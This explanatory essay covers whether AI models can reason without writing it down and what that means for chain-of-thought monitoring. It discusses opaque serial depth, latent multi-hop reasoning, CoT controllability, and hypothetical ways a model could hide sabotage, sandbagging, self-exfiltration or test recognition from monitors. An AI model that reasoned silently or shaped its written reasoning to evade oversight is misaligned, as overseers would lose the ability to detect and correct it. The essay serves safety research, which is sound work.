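# Whether AI models can reason without writing it down, and what that means for reading their intentions

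## How a language model reasons with and without written steps

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding one. Many current models write at length before they answer, setting out a plan, trying calculations, correcting mistakes and starting again. Researchers call this intermediate text the chain of thought, or CoT. It came into use because it made models better at hard problems, but people can also read it. An automated monitor, often a second language model, can check it for signs that the model intends to cheat, sabotage the task or deceive its user. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for this kind of oversight but warned that it might not remain possible.

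The text helps an overseer only to the extent that the model uses it to reason. A model that can work something out internally may leave the incriminating part unwritten. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

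### Inside one forward pass

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text and then transforms the result, drawing on facts stored during training. The lists of numbers produced along the way are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The whole computation, from input to next token, is called a forward pass. Developers fix the number of layers when they design a standard transformer, so the model runs the same number of steps per token for easy and hard questions.

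The question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died?" requires two facts. A model with room to write might produce "Euler was born in April 1707 and died in September 1783, so he was 76. Element 76 is osmium." By the time it has to produce the word "osmium", the token "76" is already in the text. That token enters at the first layer like any other, so the model can use all its layers for the one remaining lookup.

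If the model must answer at once, its earlier layers have to combine "Euler", "age" and "died" into an internal representation of 76, and later layers have to use that representation for the second lookup. The number 76 never appears in the text. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call such a hidden intermediate item the bridge entity. In their example prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They examined the two hops separately, asking whether the indirect wording made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally and whether the model then used what it had learned about him to finish the sentence.

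If 76 takes shape only after the layers that could have turned it into osmium, the model fails, although it has both facts. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and Korbak and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer it can return to earlier layers only through a written token. By rough arithmetic, a model with 80 layers that answers immediately can perform a chain of at most 80 layer-steps. If it writes 50 tokens first, the longest possible chain is about 51 × 80, or 4,080. But one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits, so the model has to spell out whatever it needs for its next steps.

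A forward pass is much better at doing things in parallel than in sequence. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that models answering without written reasoning did better at adding up the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain with the same number of links. The model can look up the separate answers in parallel, but in a chain it needs each answer before it can look up the next.

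In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he posted two test questions on the forecasting site Manifold. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The harder one asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). The prediction looked reasonable at the time. As late as November 2024, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) described earlier work as showing that models struggled with two-hop questions like these, and observed that if the limit were fundamental, many complex tasks would also require written reasoning.

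This limit was not fundamental. When Greenblatt ran Gao's questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered the easier one correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 20% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 80% when Greenblatt added filler tokens, which are text unrelated to the problem that gives the model more positions at which to compute. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. Newer models have gone further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) puts that OpenAI model's limit at roughly four or five hops.

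### Where the ability comes from

Models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He regards the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

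The usual score for pretraining is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to each token that in fact came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. For a text of two tokens:

- Model A gives them 0.5 and 0.125: loss (0.693 + 2.079) / 2 = 1.386, perplexity 4.
- Model B gives them 0.5 and 0.5: loss 0.693, perplexity 2.

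On average, Model A is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and Model B as if it were choosing between two. A lower number is better. The model also can't write notes of its own during pretraining. It must predict each token in one forward pass over text that somebody else wrote, so if a sentence about Euler's age ends in "osmium" without mentioning 76, the model scores better if it does both lookups internally.

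Written reasoning came later, at first through prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a prompt included a few worked examples with their intermediate steps, sufficiently large models wrote out steps of their own and got more problems right. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, ahead of a version of GPT-3 trained for the task and paired with a separate checker.

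Developers then began to train for it. Pachocki recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him such training would scale. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common method, in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model on long worked solutions and then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. On the Euler question, the model would write a batch of attempts, the checker would compare each final answer with "osmium", and the update would make the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. In the pure form of this method, the checker does not evaluate the intermediate steps.

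That last detail is a large part of why people read the steps. Training pushes a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless, whereas this kind of training pushes its reasoning only to lead to a correct result. Korbak and colleagues infer that the chain of thought may contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. They mention traces in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

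### Three ways to leave reasoning unwritten

The phrase "reasoning without writing" covers several situations, and people sometimes cite evidence about one as if it bore on another.

An ordinary transformer may write no reasoning at all, because the user has switched it off or the prompt demands an immediate answer. If the model still replies "osmium", it either did both lookups in the forward pass or had memorised the combination. To make memorisation less likely, researchers invent questions that nobody is likely to have written down before. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without written reasoning. Researchers sometimes express this as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model solves with a 50% success rate.

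A model may also write reasoning that it does not need. Asked which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death, a strong model may well write that Euler died at 76 even if it could have named osmium straight away. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so, which is a habit that training can change. While the habit lasts, a monitor can catch a good deal of misconduct by reading the written reasoning. But when a model writes only out of habit, reasoning that shows no misconduct is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model could have done the objectionable part in its activations and written out the rest.

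Finally, developers can build a model to reason in its activations. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so if it works out the number 76 too late in one run to look up the element, it can still do so in the next. Other designs pass activations from one step to the next without producing a token in between. Subramani suspects that looping helps hidden reasoning more than the added steps alone would suggest, because the model gets repeated chances to retrieve facts and carries far more than one token's worth of information between loops. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to disclose enough about their designs for outsiders to judge how much hidden reasoning they allow, using opaque serial depth as a proxy. This is the longest chain of computation a system can perform without an interpretable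 step such as text.

The term "latent" is confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Greenblatt uses it for any answer a model gives without a chain of thought, while Korbak and colleagues use "latent reasoning models" for architectures that reason in activations. A standard transformer that immediately names osmium is reasoning latently in Greenblatt's sense, though nobody designed it to do so.

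### Faithful traces and useful ones

The reasoning a model writes may not accurately reflect the computation that produced its answer. How accurately it does so is called faithfulness. Researchers cannot simply read the computation, so they test faithfulness indirectly. For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures how much a model's written reasoning helps a predictor guess the model's answer to a slightly altered question.

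Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what the observer can see, so it depends on the observer as well as the model. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose output is perfectly faithful but in French, which a monitor that can't read French can't use. They score monitorability by multiplying the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

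A trace can be incomplete, or even untruthful, and still expose misconduct. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes an invented example. A model is given a mathematics problem that is too hard for it, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". Its written reasoning contains a failed attempt at the problem, a claim that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and the question of what 16 plus 7 is. The model then answers 23. The trace never discloses that the model used the clue, so it is unfaithful by a strict standard, but an attentive reader can still see that the answer did not come from solving the problem.

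METR then tested real models, including Claude Opus 4, on questions they had got wrong ten times out of ten, this time supplying clues to the answers. It gave a detector built on OpenAI's o3 the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions, which comes to about 0.955 on Guan and colleagues' scale. Detection stayed at about 99% even for clues so simple that the models could understand them without written reasoning, although the traces for simple clues were often unfaithful. The conditions favoured detection, because METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and a trace that struggles with a problem and then suddenly gives the right number is easy to spot. Sabotage during ordinary work might leave far fewer signs.

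A poor monitor can also fail when it has good information. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had models analyse code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three language models the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. For one model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. The jury approved one analysis that blamed a buffer overflow on embedded null characters, although the C functions involved all stop at the same null character. Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the written steps were connected to the computation. When they suppressed the activation pattern that matched the steps, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to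 11 for random patterns. That difference is modest, so the experiment is better evidence that the jury was weak than that the written reasoning was faithful.

### What is in dispute

Do more capable models still need to write down the reasoning people most want to read? If they have less need to, how can anyone tell what they intend?

Hard problems may keep forcing models to reason in text. Korbak and colleagues argue that in a transformer any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the chain of thought, and that many of the gravest harms probably require such chains. But better pretraining may reduce the need for written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, and they expect models to become harder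 to monitor as they scale. Others think the main threat to monitoring comes from developers' choices about architecture and training, a recurring concern in Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*.

All of these could be partly right, but they lead to different advice. A company can decline to build a looped transformer, but it can hardly stop making its models better at prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has fallen about seven times faster for OpenAI's models since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. How much this matters also depends on how much reasoning a model needs to misbehave. Subramani guesses that a model would need zero to three hops for simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and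 a great many to copy itself out of its developer's control.

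## The view that hard problems still force models to reason in text

An AI model trying to copy its own weights off a company's servers unnoticed would have to find out what security was in place, make a plan, carry it out over many actions and change it when something failed. The strongest part of Korbak and colleagues' case concerns tasks like this. They argue that the most severe harms usually require advanced capabilities such as planning, and that planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for further reasoning. Once the reasoning gets long enough, a transformer has to keep those results in its chain of thought.

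Activations can also hold intermediate results, but only a written token can carry one from the last layers back to the first. Each layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so a chain of unwritten reasoning can't pass through more layers than the model has, even if the input is thousands of words long.

Korbak and colleagues call the resulting claim the externalized reasoning property. It holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default, people can understand what the model writes there. The arrangement of layers supports only the first part. For the second, Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining, since a model that has learned to predict human text tends to use words as people do. They accept that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings that nobody can decode.

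Korbak and colleagues also think monitoring has a firmer basis when a model needs to think out loud than when it merely tends to. A developer who penalises long reasoning may teach a model to skip steps, and a model may come to recognise that somebody reads its reasoning. These pressures have less effect when the task requires written reasoning, because a model that stops writing does worse at the task. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites stress tests on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. Researchers looked for prompts that would let the models evade a monitor while still performing well, but the models struggled to do both. Korbak and colleagues think it is unclear, though, how much of what monitors have caught so far came from models that needed to write and how much from models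 that merely tended to.

### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theory gives the argument stronger support. Theorists describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take in some values and pass on a result. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would determine how long the computation took. A wide, shallow circuit performs many operations in parallel but few in sequence.

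A longer input gives the model more positions to process in a forward pass, but the number of layers stays the same. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, whatever a transformer computes in one pass falls into TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

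TC⁰ includes many problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers. But if standard conjectures hold, it excludes some that look simple. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several: tracking the state of a finite-state machine, deciding whether a directed network has a route from one point to another, and solving linear equations.

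The limited precision of real hardware may make models weaker still. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a transformer that stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, as actual models do. One forward pass then falls into a smaller class of circuits, which lack majority gates and can't even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

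### What written steps add

Li and colleagues then prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, if it is allowed to write T steps. In their construction, each token records the value of one gate. At each step the model looks up the gate's two inputs, which are either in the question or among the tokens it has already written, then computes the gate's value and writes it down. The value has reached the top layer by the time it is written, but as a token it enters again at the bottom, so the next step can use all the layers to build on it.

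How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal work out what a somewhat idealised transformer can solve as its chain of thought grows with the length of the input, *n*:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still not route-finding in a directed network |
| About *n* | Everything that a finite-state machine can recognise |
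| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short chain of thought adds little because a wide circuit can imitate it. Ten steps with two possible tokens each allow 1,024 chains. As Li and colleagues explain, a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one whose steps fit together. A thousand such steps allow about 10³⁰¹ chains, too many for any circuit to try.

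Repeated squaring is an example of a problem that seems to require one step after another. Take the number 3 and the prime 101. Square the number, divide by 101, keep the remainder, and do the same again:

3 → 9 → 81 → 97 → 16 → 54 → 88

For instance, 81 squared is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 97 when divided by 101. A model that writes down each remainder has to do only one squaring and one division at a time, however long the sequence. A model that answers at once has to fit the whole sequence into its layers, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The layers might have room for six squarings, but not for six thousand done one by one.

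Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, with primes below 1,000, and on combining a series of permutations of five objects. On the permutations, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models with one did well unless they had very few layers. A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from during training. To control for this, they trained other models to predict the partial results without being able to write them down and reuse them. Those models still did much worse on the serial problems than models with a chain of thought.

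In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine what a trained model can still do without its written reasoning. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. They prove that a model can do no better than this ceiling if its reasoning is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on the content of that reasoning. Training can't overcome this limit, because it applies to what the transformer can compute when it runs.

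In their main test, models had to multiply a sequence of elements from a group of 60 symmetries. Small transformers that learned to write the running product gave correct answers at every length, up to 128 elements. When He and colleagues replaced the written products with irrelevant tokens, the same models scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for blind guessing.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of four open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and that of the largest, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school competition. Nobody knows how well a transformer could do on either benchmark without written reasoning, so the drop is evidence that these models depended on their text, but not that every transformer would have to. The largest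 model also solved the most MATH-500 problems without its reasoning, 33% against 13% for the weakest, but the share of problems for which the models needed the text hardly changed with size.

### How deep the unwritten part can go

If long reasoning has to pass through text, it matters how long it can get before it does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose opaque serial depth as the measure. Counting layers would be simpler, but designers disagree about what makes up a layer, and some layers do more in sequence than others. They use circuit depth instead, and the definition works as follows:

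1. Treat everything the system computes as one large circuit, with the output of each forward pass connected to the input of the next.
2. Allow only simple gates, which either combine two numbers (by adding them, say, or taking the larger) or apply a basic function to one number.
3. Mark the points in the circuit that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model these are the input and output tokens.
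4. For each marked point, find the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it from earlier marked points. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth.

They also limit the size of the circuit, because a huge lookup table could otherwise replace almost any computation. Most gates take only two numbers, so adding up a long list takes several rounds. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, and a thousand numbers take ten rounds. Transformers consist largely of sums like these, which account for most of their depth.

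Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on depth from circuits they can write down. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds are 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

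They also wrote a program that calculates a bound on depth in seconds, although it overestimates by about 28%. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Their example has 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for it, against 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. This single comparison is weak evidence for that, since their example has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, which explains much of the difference. The comparison does show that a developer can add many parameters without adding depth.

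### Redwood's version

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging a point by whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what it contains, or by what training optimised it to do, but they leave the decision to whoever uses the measure. In September 2026 Redwood Research published a more specific but fairly permissive rule, which it designed so that people could apply it before training begins. A step in the computation counts as interpretable under these conditions:

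- Pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step. Code and images qualify as well as prose.
- The step produces only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a known function.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded activations.

Redwood Research adds that training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers to suit later layers. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't affect the count. Even if they turn the chain of thought into gibberish, Redwood still classes it as interpretable. This lets a company work out the count from its plans, before it knows how the model will write. The count therefore measures how far a model can reason between tokens, and someone has to check separately whether the tokens make sense.

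Redwood also counts gates differently. Any function of two 32-bit values counts as one step, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer this gives roughly

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

where the hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and an input of 1,048,576 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89. The whole model has a depth of about 60 × 89 = 5,340.

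Doubling the length of the input would raise this figure only to 5,400, and doubling the hidden size only to 5,580. Doubling the number of layers would double it to 10,680. As a check, the formula gives 1,976 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, close to the 1,954 that Redwood gets from a detailed count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is 4,490, so figures on the two scales can't be compared directly.

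By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that uses a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Redwood doesn't know the depth of closed models but would be surprised if any exceeded twice that figure. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Redwood considers counting these steps a flaw in its definition of depth, because such a procedure can't do any dangerous thinking. Kimi-K3's depth is unusually high for its number of layers because of how it carries information along the text, and Redwood does find that somewhat concerning.

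Depth has grown slowly. In open-weight models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under a standard recipe for allocating training compute, parameters grow with the square root of compute, so depth grows with its eighth root, and doubling it would take 256 times the compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to double every three to four years. Developers have lengthened models' chains of reasoning mainly by letting them write more, which keeps the reasoning visible. If developers fed activations back in place of tokens, models could reason at length without writing it down, since a thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand.

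### How much the limit rules out

The limit applies only to steps that must be done in order, and many problems have fewer of those than they seem to. Suppose somebody shuffles five cups 1,024 times and asks where each cup ends up. Tracking the cups one shuffle at a time takes 1,024 steps. But two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so one can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, repeat this with the results, and finish in ten rounds.

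In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use this idea to design a transformer that needs about four layers for each doubling of the input's length, plus five. They calculate that 32 layers are enough to follow a finite-state machine through 107 symbols, and 80 layers through about 440,000. Following such a machine is one of the problems supposedly beyond a single forward pass. The earlier theorems still hold, because they concern inputs that grow without limit, but they don't rule out a particular model solving every case that anyone is likely to give it.

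Networks can learn such rearrangements from examples. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to combine permutations and found that handling sequences twice as long took about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the network's width added only about seven permutations. In He and colleagues' experiments, small networks could follow about 8 multiplications with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, without writing out any steps. An eight-layer network that did one multiplication per layer could have followed only eight.

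Some problems probably can't be compressed in this way, and planning may be one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that no low-depth circuit can solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, assuming some widely believed conjectures are true. This supports the view that elaborate schemes need text. But the result is about methods that work in every case, and a model with a harmful goal needs only a plan that works in its own situation.

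A problem can also contain a pattern that makes most of the work unnecessary. In the squaring example, the remainders repeat every 20 steps from the second squaring on, so the remainder after a million and two squarings is 81, the same as after two. A model that had learned this cycle could skip almost all of the chain. Cryptographers who want a slow puzzle avoid this by choosing a modulus with secret factors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the hardness assumption.

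Actual models often fall far short of what their depth would allow. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the group problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Without written reasoning, none of the models scored above 3%, even with only four rotations to combine. They did just as badly on two other groups for which a shallow circuit could score 100%, so the theoretical limit can't explain their failure. Subramani's estimate that GPT-6 Astra manages four or five hops is also low compared with the dozens of layers in a large model. These results support the view that present models need written reasoning for hard problems, but they are weak evidence about future models, which could improve a great deal without getting any deeper.

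Nobody has worked out how much serial reasoning a plan to sabotage a codebase would take. Redwood expects several tasks to take a lot, including starting an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company and performing well in training in order to gain power later. It argues that a model could consider many strategies in parallel but might still have to develop and revise any one of them step by step. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks are likely to require extended serial reasoning, and otherwise leave the question open. They add that some dangerous actions will take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

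A task can also force a model to write out a lot of reasoning but not the part that reveals its intentions. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to overhaul its access controls. The agent has to trace who can access what and test each change, and an honest engineer would write all of that down too. Deciding to leave a way in might take only one unwritten step. Korbak and colleagues concede that the visible reasoning on a hard task may be entirely benign while the incriminating part stays hidden. The theorems of He and colleagues don't rule this out either, because they apply even if the text is unfaithful or unreadable.

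The argument that models must write out hard reasoning is stronger for long plans than for brief decisions. A goal that training has already built into a model's weights may require no reasoning, and the model can act on it at any token. Korbak and colleagues themselves expect that as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it down.

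## The view that better pretraining makes written reasoning less necessary

A developer could make its model harder to monitor just by training a base model that predicts text better, which every developer is already trying to do. (A base model is one that has finished pretraining and has had no further training.) This could happen even if the developer kept the model's architecture unchanged and never penalised what the model writes in its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) made this case in December 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. It argues that each improvement in a base model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, reliably increases how much work the finished model can do without putting its reasoning into words.

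### What a model must work out to predict text

Silent reasoning helps a model predict the end of the sentence about Euler, "osmium", and computer code contains many similar cases. A programmer who has written a function to find the median of a list might add a test stating that the median of 14, 3 and 9 is 9. A model that can sort three numbers internally will give that last 9 a higher probability than one that can only guess a plausible number.

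Code matters here because OpenAI used it to measure progress. When Pachocki published the perplexities of the company's base models in November 2026, he conceded that the figures would help competitors but wanted developers to have a common measure to base safety standards on. The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the scores measure how well each model predicts the next token of code that OpenAI had kept out of training. They don't measure whether a model can complete a task, though Raschka finds it fascinating how closely they track how good the models seem in use.

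A model's perplexity can fall without any improvement in its unwritten reasoning. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, and predicting one of them takes two lookups that aren't written down. A model that learns to do the lookups might raise the probability of that token from 0.01 to 0.9. Its loss on the token falls by ln 90, or 4.5, so its average loss falls by 0.00045. Another model never learns the lookups but becomes slightly surer of 4,000 easy tokens, raising their probability from 0.900 to 0.901. Its average loss falls by 0.00044. The two improvements look nearly the same on a chart of perplexity, although only the first involves new reasoning.

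Once a model improves enough to give most easy tokens a probability close to 1, nearly all its remaining loss comes from hard ones. Some are hard because nobody could know them, such as the name a programmer picked for a variable. Others require a calculation or several facts at once, and a developer who wants lower perplexity eventually needs a model that gets more of these right. This is a reason to expect a connection between perplexity and ability, but it doesn't show which abilities will appear at which score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted that.

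### What OpenAI found

On 10 November 2026, twelve days before Pachocki's post, OpenAI published its study of how a model's development affects monitorability. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. As proxies for monitorability, they tracked no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on instruction while still doing the task.

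Lower perplexity improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and so did some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Based on all these results, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to get harder.

draganover credits OpenAI with publishing the relationship between its base models' perplexities and their no-CoT time horizons, and wants every frontier developer to do the same. A time horizon is easy to grasp but less helpful for working out how the model solved the problems. A person might need two minutes to multiply a pair of three-digit numbers and two minutes to remember which of several theorems applies to a problem. The multiplication takes several steps in order, while the second problem may need only good recall. A model could extend its time horizon a good deal through problems of the second kind and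 still be poor at long chains.

The two proxies also stand for different threats. Suppose a company asks a model to fix a billing program, and the model has a reason to leave one error in place. With enough no-CoT capability, it can decide to leave the error without writing anything about it. A model with enough controllability can reason at length in text but keep the error out of what it writes, just as a model told to solve a problem without using the word "prime" might talk about numbers with no divisors other than 1 and themselves. A model with both abilities could do some of its reasoning without writing it down and disguise some of what it does write.

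In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and that larger models had more control but further post-training reduced it. Eight months later, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase it, which is surprising given the earlier result. The findings could both be true, because post-training covers many methods and its effect may depend on the tasks, the length of the run and the starting model. Still, the newer result means that developers can't count on more reinforcement learning to prevent a model from controlling its reasoning.

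The effect of model-generated data is easier to understand. If a developer trains a new model on text that includes older models' reasoning, the new model learns to write chains of thought much as it learns to write letters or recipes. It may then be able to rewrite them on request just as easily. This explanation is only plausible, and others would also fit.

Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. Both measure what a model can do when a tester demands it, which may differ from what it does unprompted. The models in METR's experiment could have used the simplest clues without writing, but their written reasoning still revealed that they had used them. The proxies also don't account for the monitor. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), larger and more capable models generally made better monitors, so better pretraining may help one model reason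 silently and also help another catch it. A better monitor can detect fainter hints in the text, but that doesn't help if there are none.

OpenAI had mixed incentives for reaching this conclusion. The company has relied on the chain of thought in its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use, so it had little to gain from reporting that this basis was weakening. But a weakening that follows from intelligence itself reflects less badly on a developer than one that follows from its design decisions. That is a reason to want the same measurements from other companies. Anthropic has also released perplexity scores for its pretrained models, according to draganover.

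### How more reasoning could fit into one pass

Better pretraining doesn't add layers to a model, so if the model can do more before it has to write, it must be making better use of the layers it has. It could do this in several ways.

A model with better pretraining might need less written reasoning because it knows more. In the written answer to the Euler question, the model worked out his age from two dates before it looked up an element. A model that remembers that Euler died at 76 can skip the first step. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge, and few would dispute that larger models trained on more text remember more. Remembered results, or even remembered answers to a public benchmark, could help explain why the largest of He and colleagues' models solved the most MATH-500 problems without its reasoning. Extra knowledge of this kind isn't very worrying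 for oversight, because remembering Euler's age doesn't help a model conceal a plan.

A model might also learn to merge several steps into one. An experienced chess player sees at a glance that a king is trapped, while a beginner has to check each square. There is good evidence that networks can do something similar, but most of it comes from small ones. Small networks trained by He and colleagues merged multiplications, but only after training on exactly that task. The Qwen3 models, which had learned from ordinary text, failed at a similar one. It is still uncertain how often pretraining on general text makes networks merge steps. Which steps merge matters a lot for monitoring. If a model comes to recognise a staged test as quickly as it recognises a French sentence, it will not need to write "this looks like a test" before acting on it.

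Another possibility is that a better model retrieves facts earlier. If an 80-layer model finds the number 76 in layer 20 instead of layer 50, it has 60 layers left to find osmium instead of 30, which may leave room for a third lookup. Yang and colleagues' study of two-hop questions partly supports this. In the models they tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, the first hop became more reliable as models grew, but the second did not. Later models have improved at the second hop too, since several can now answer such questions, but that doesn't show whether earlier retrieval was the reason.

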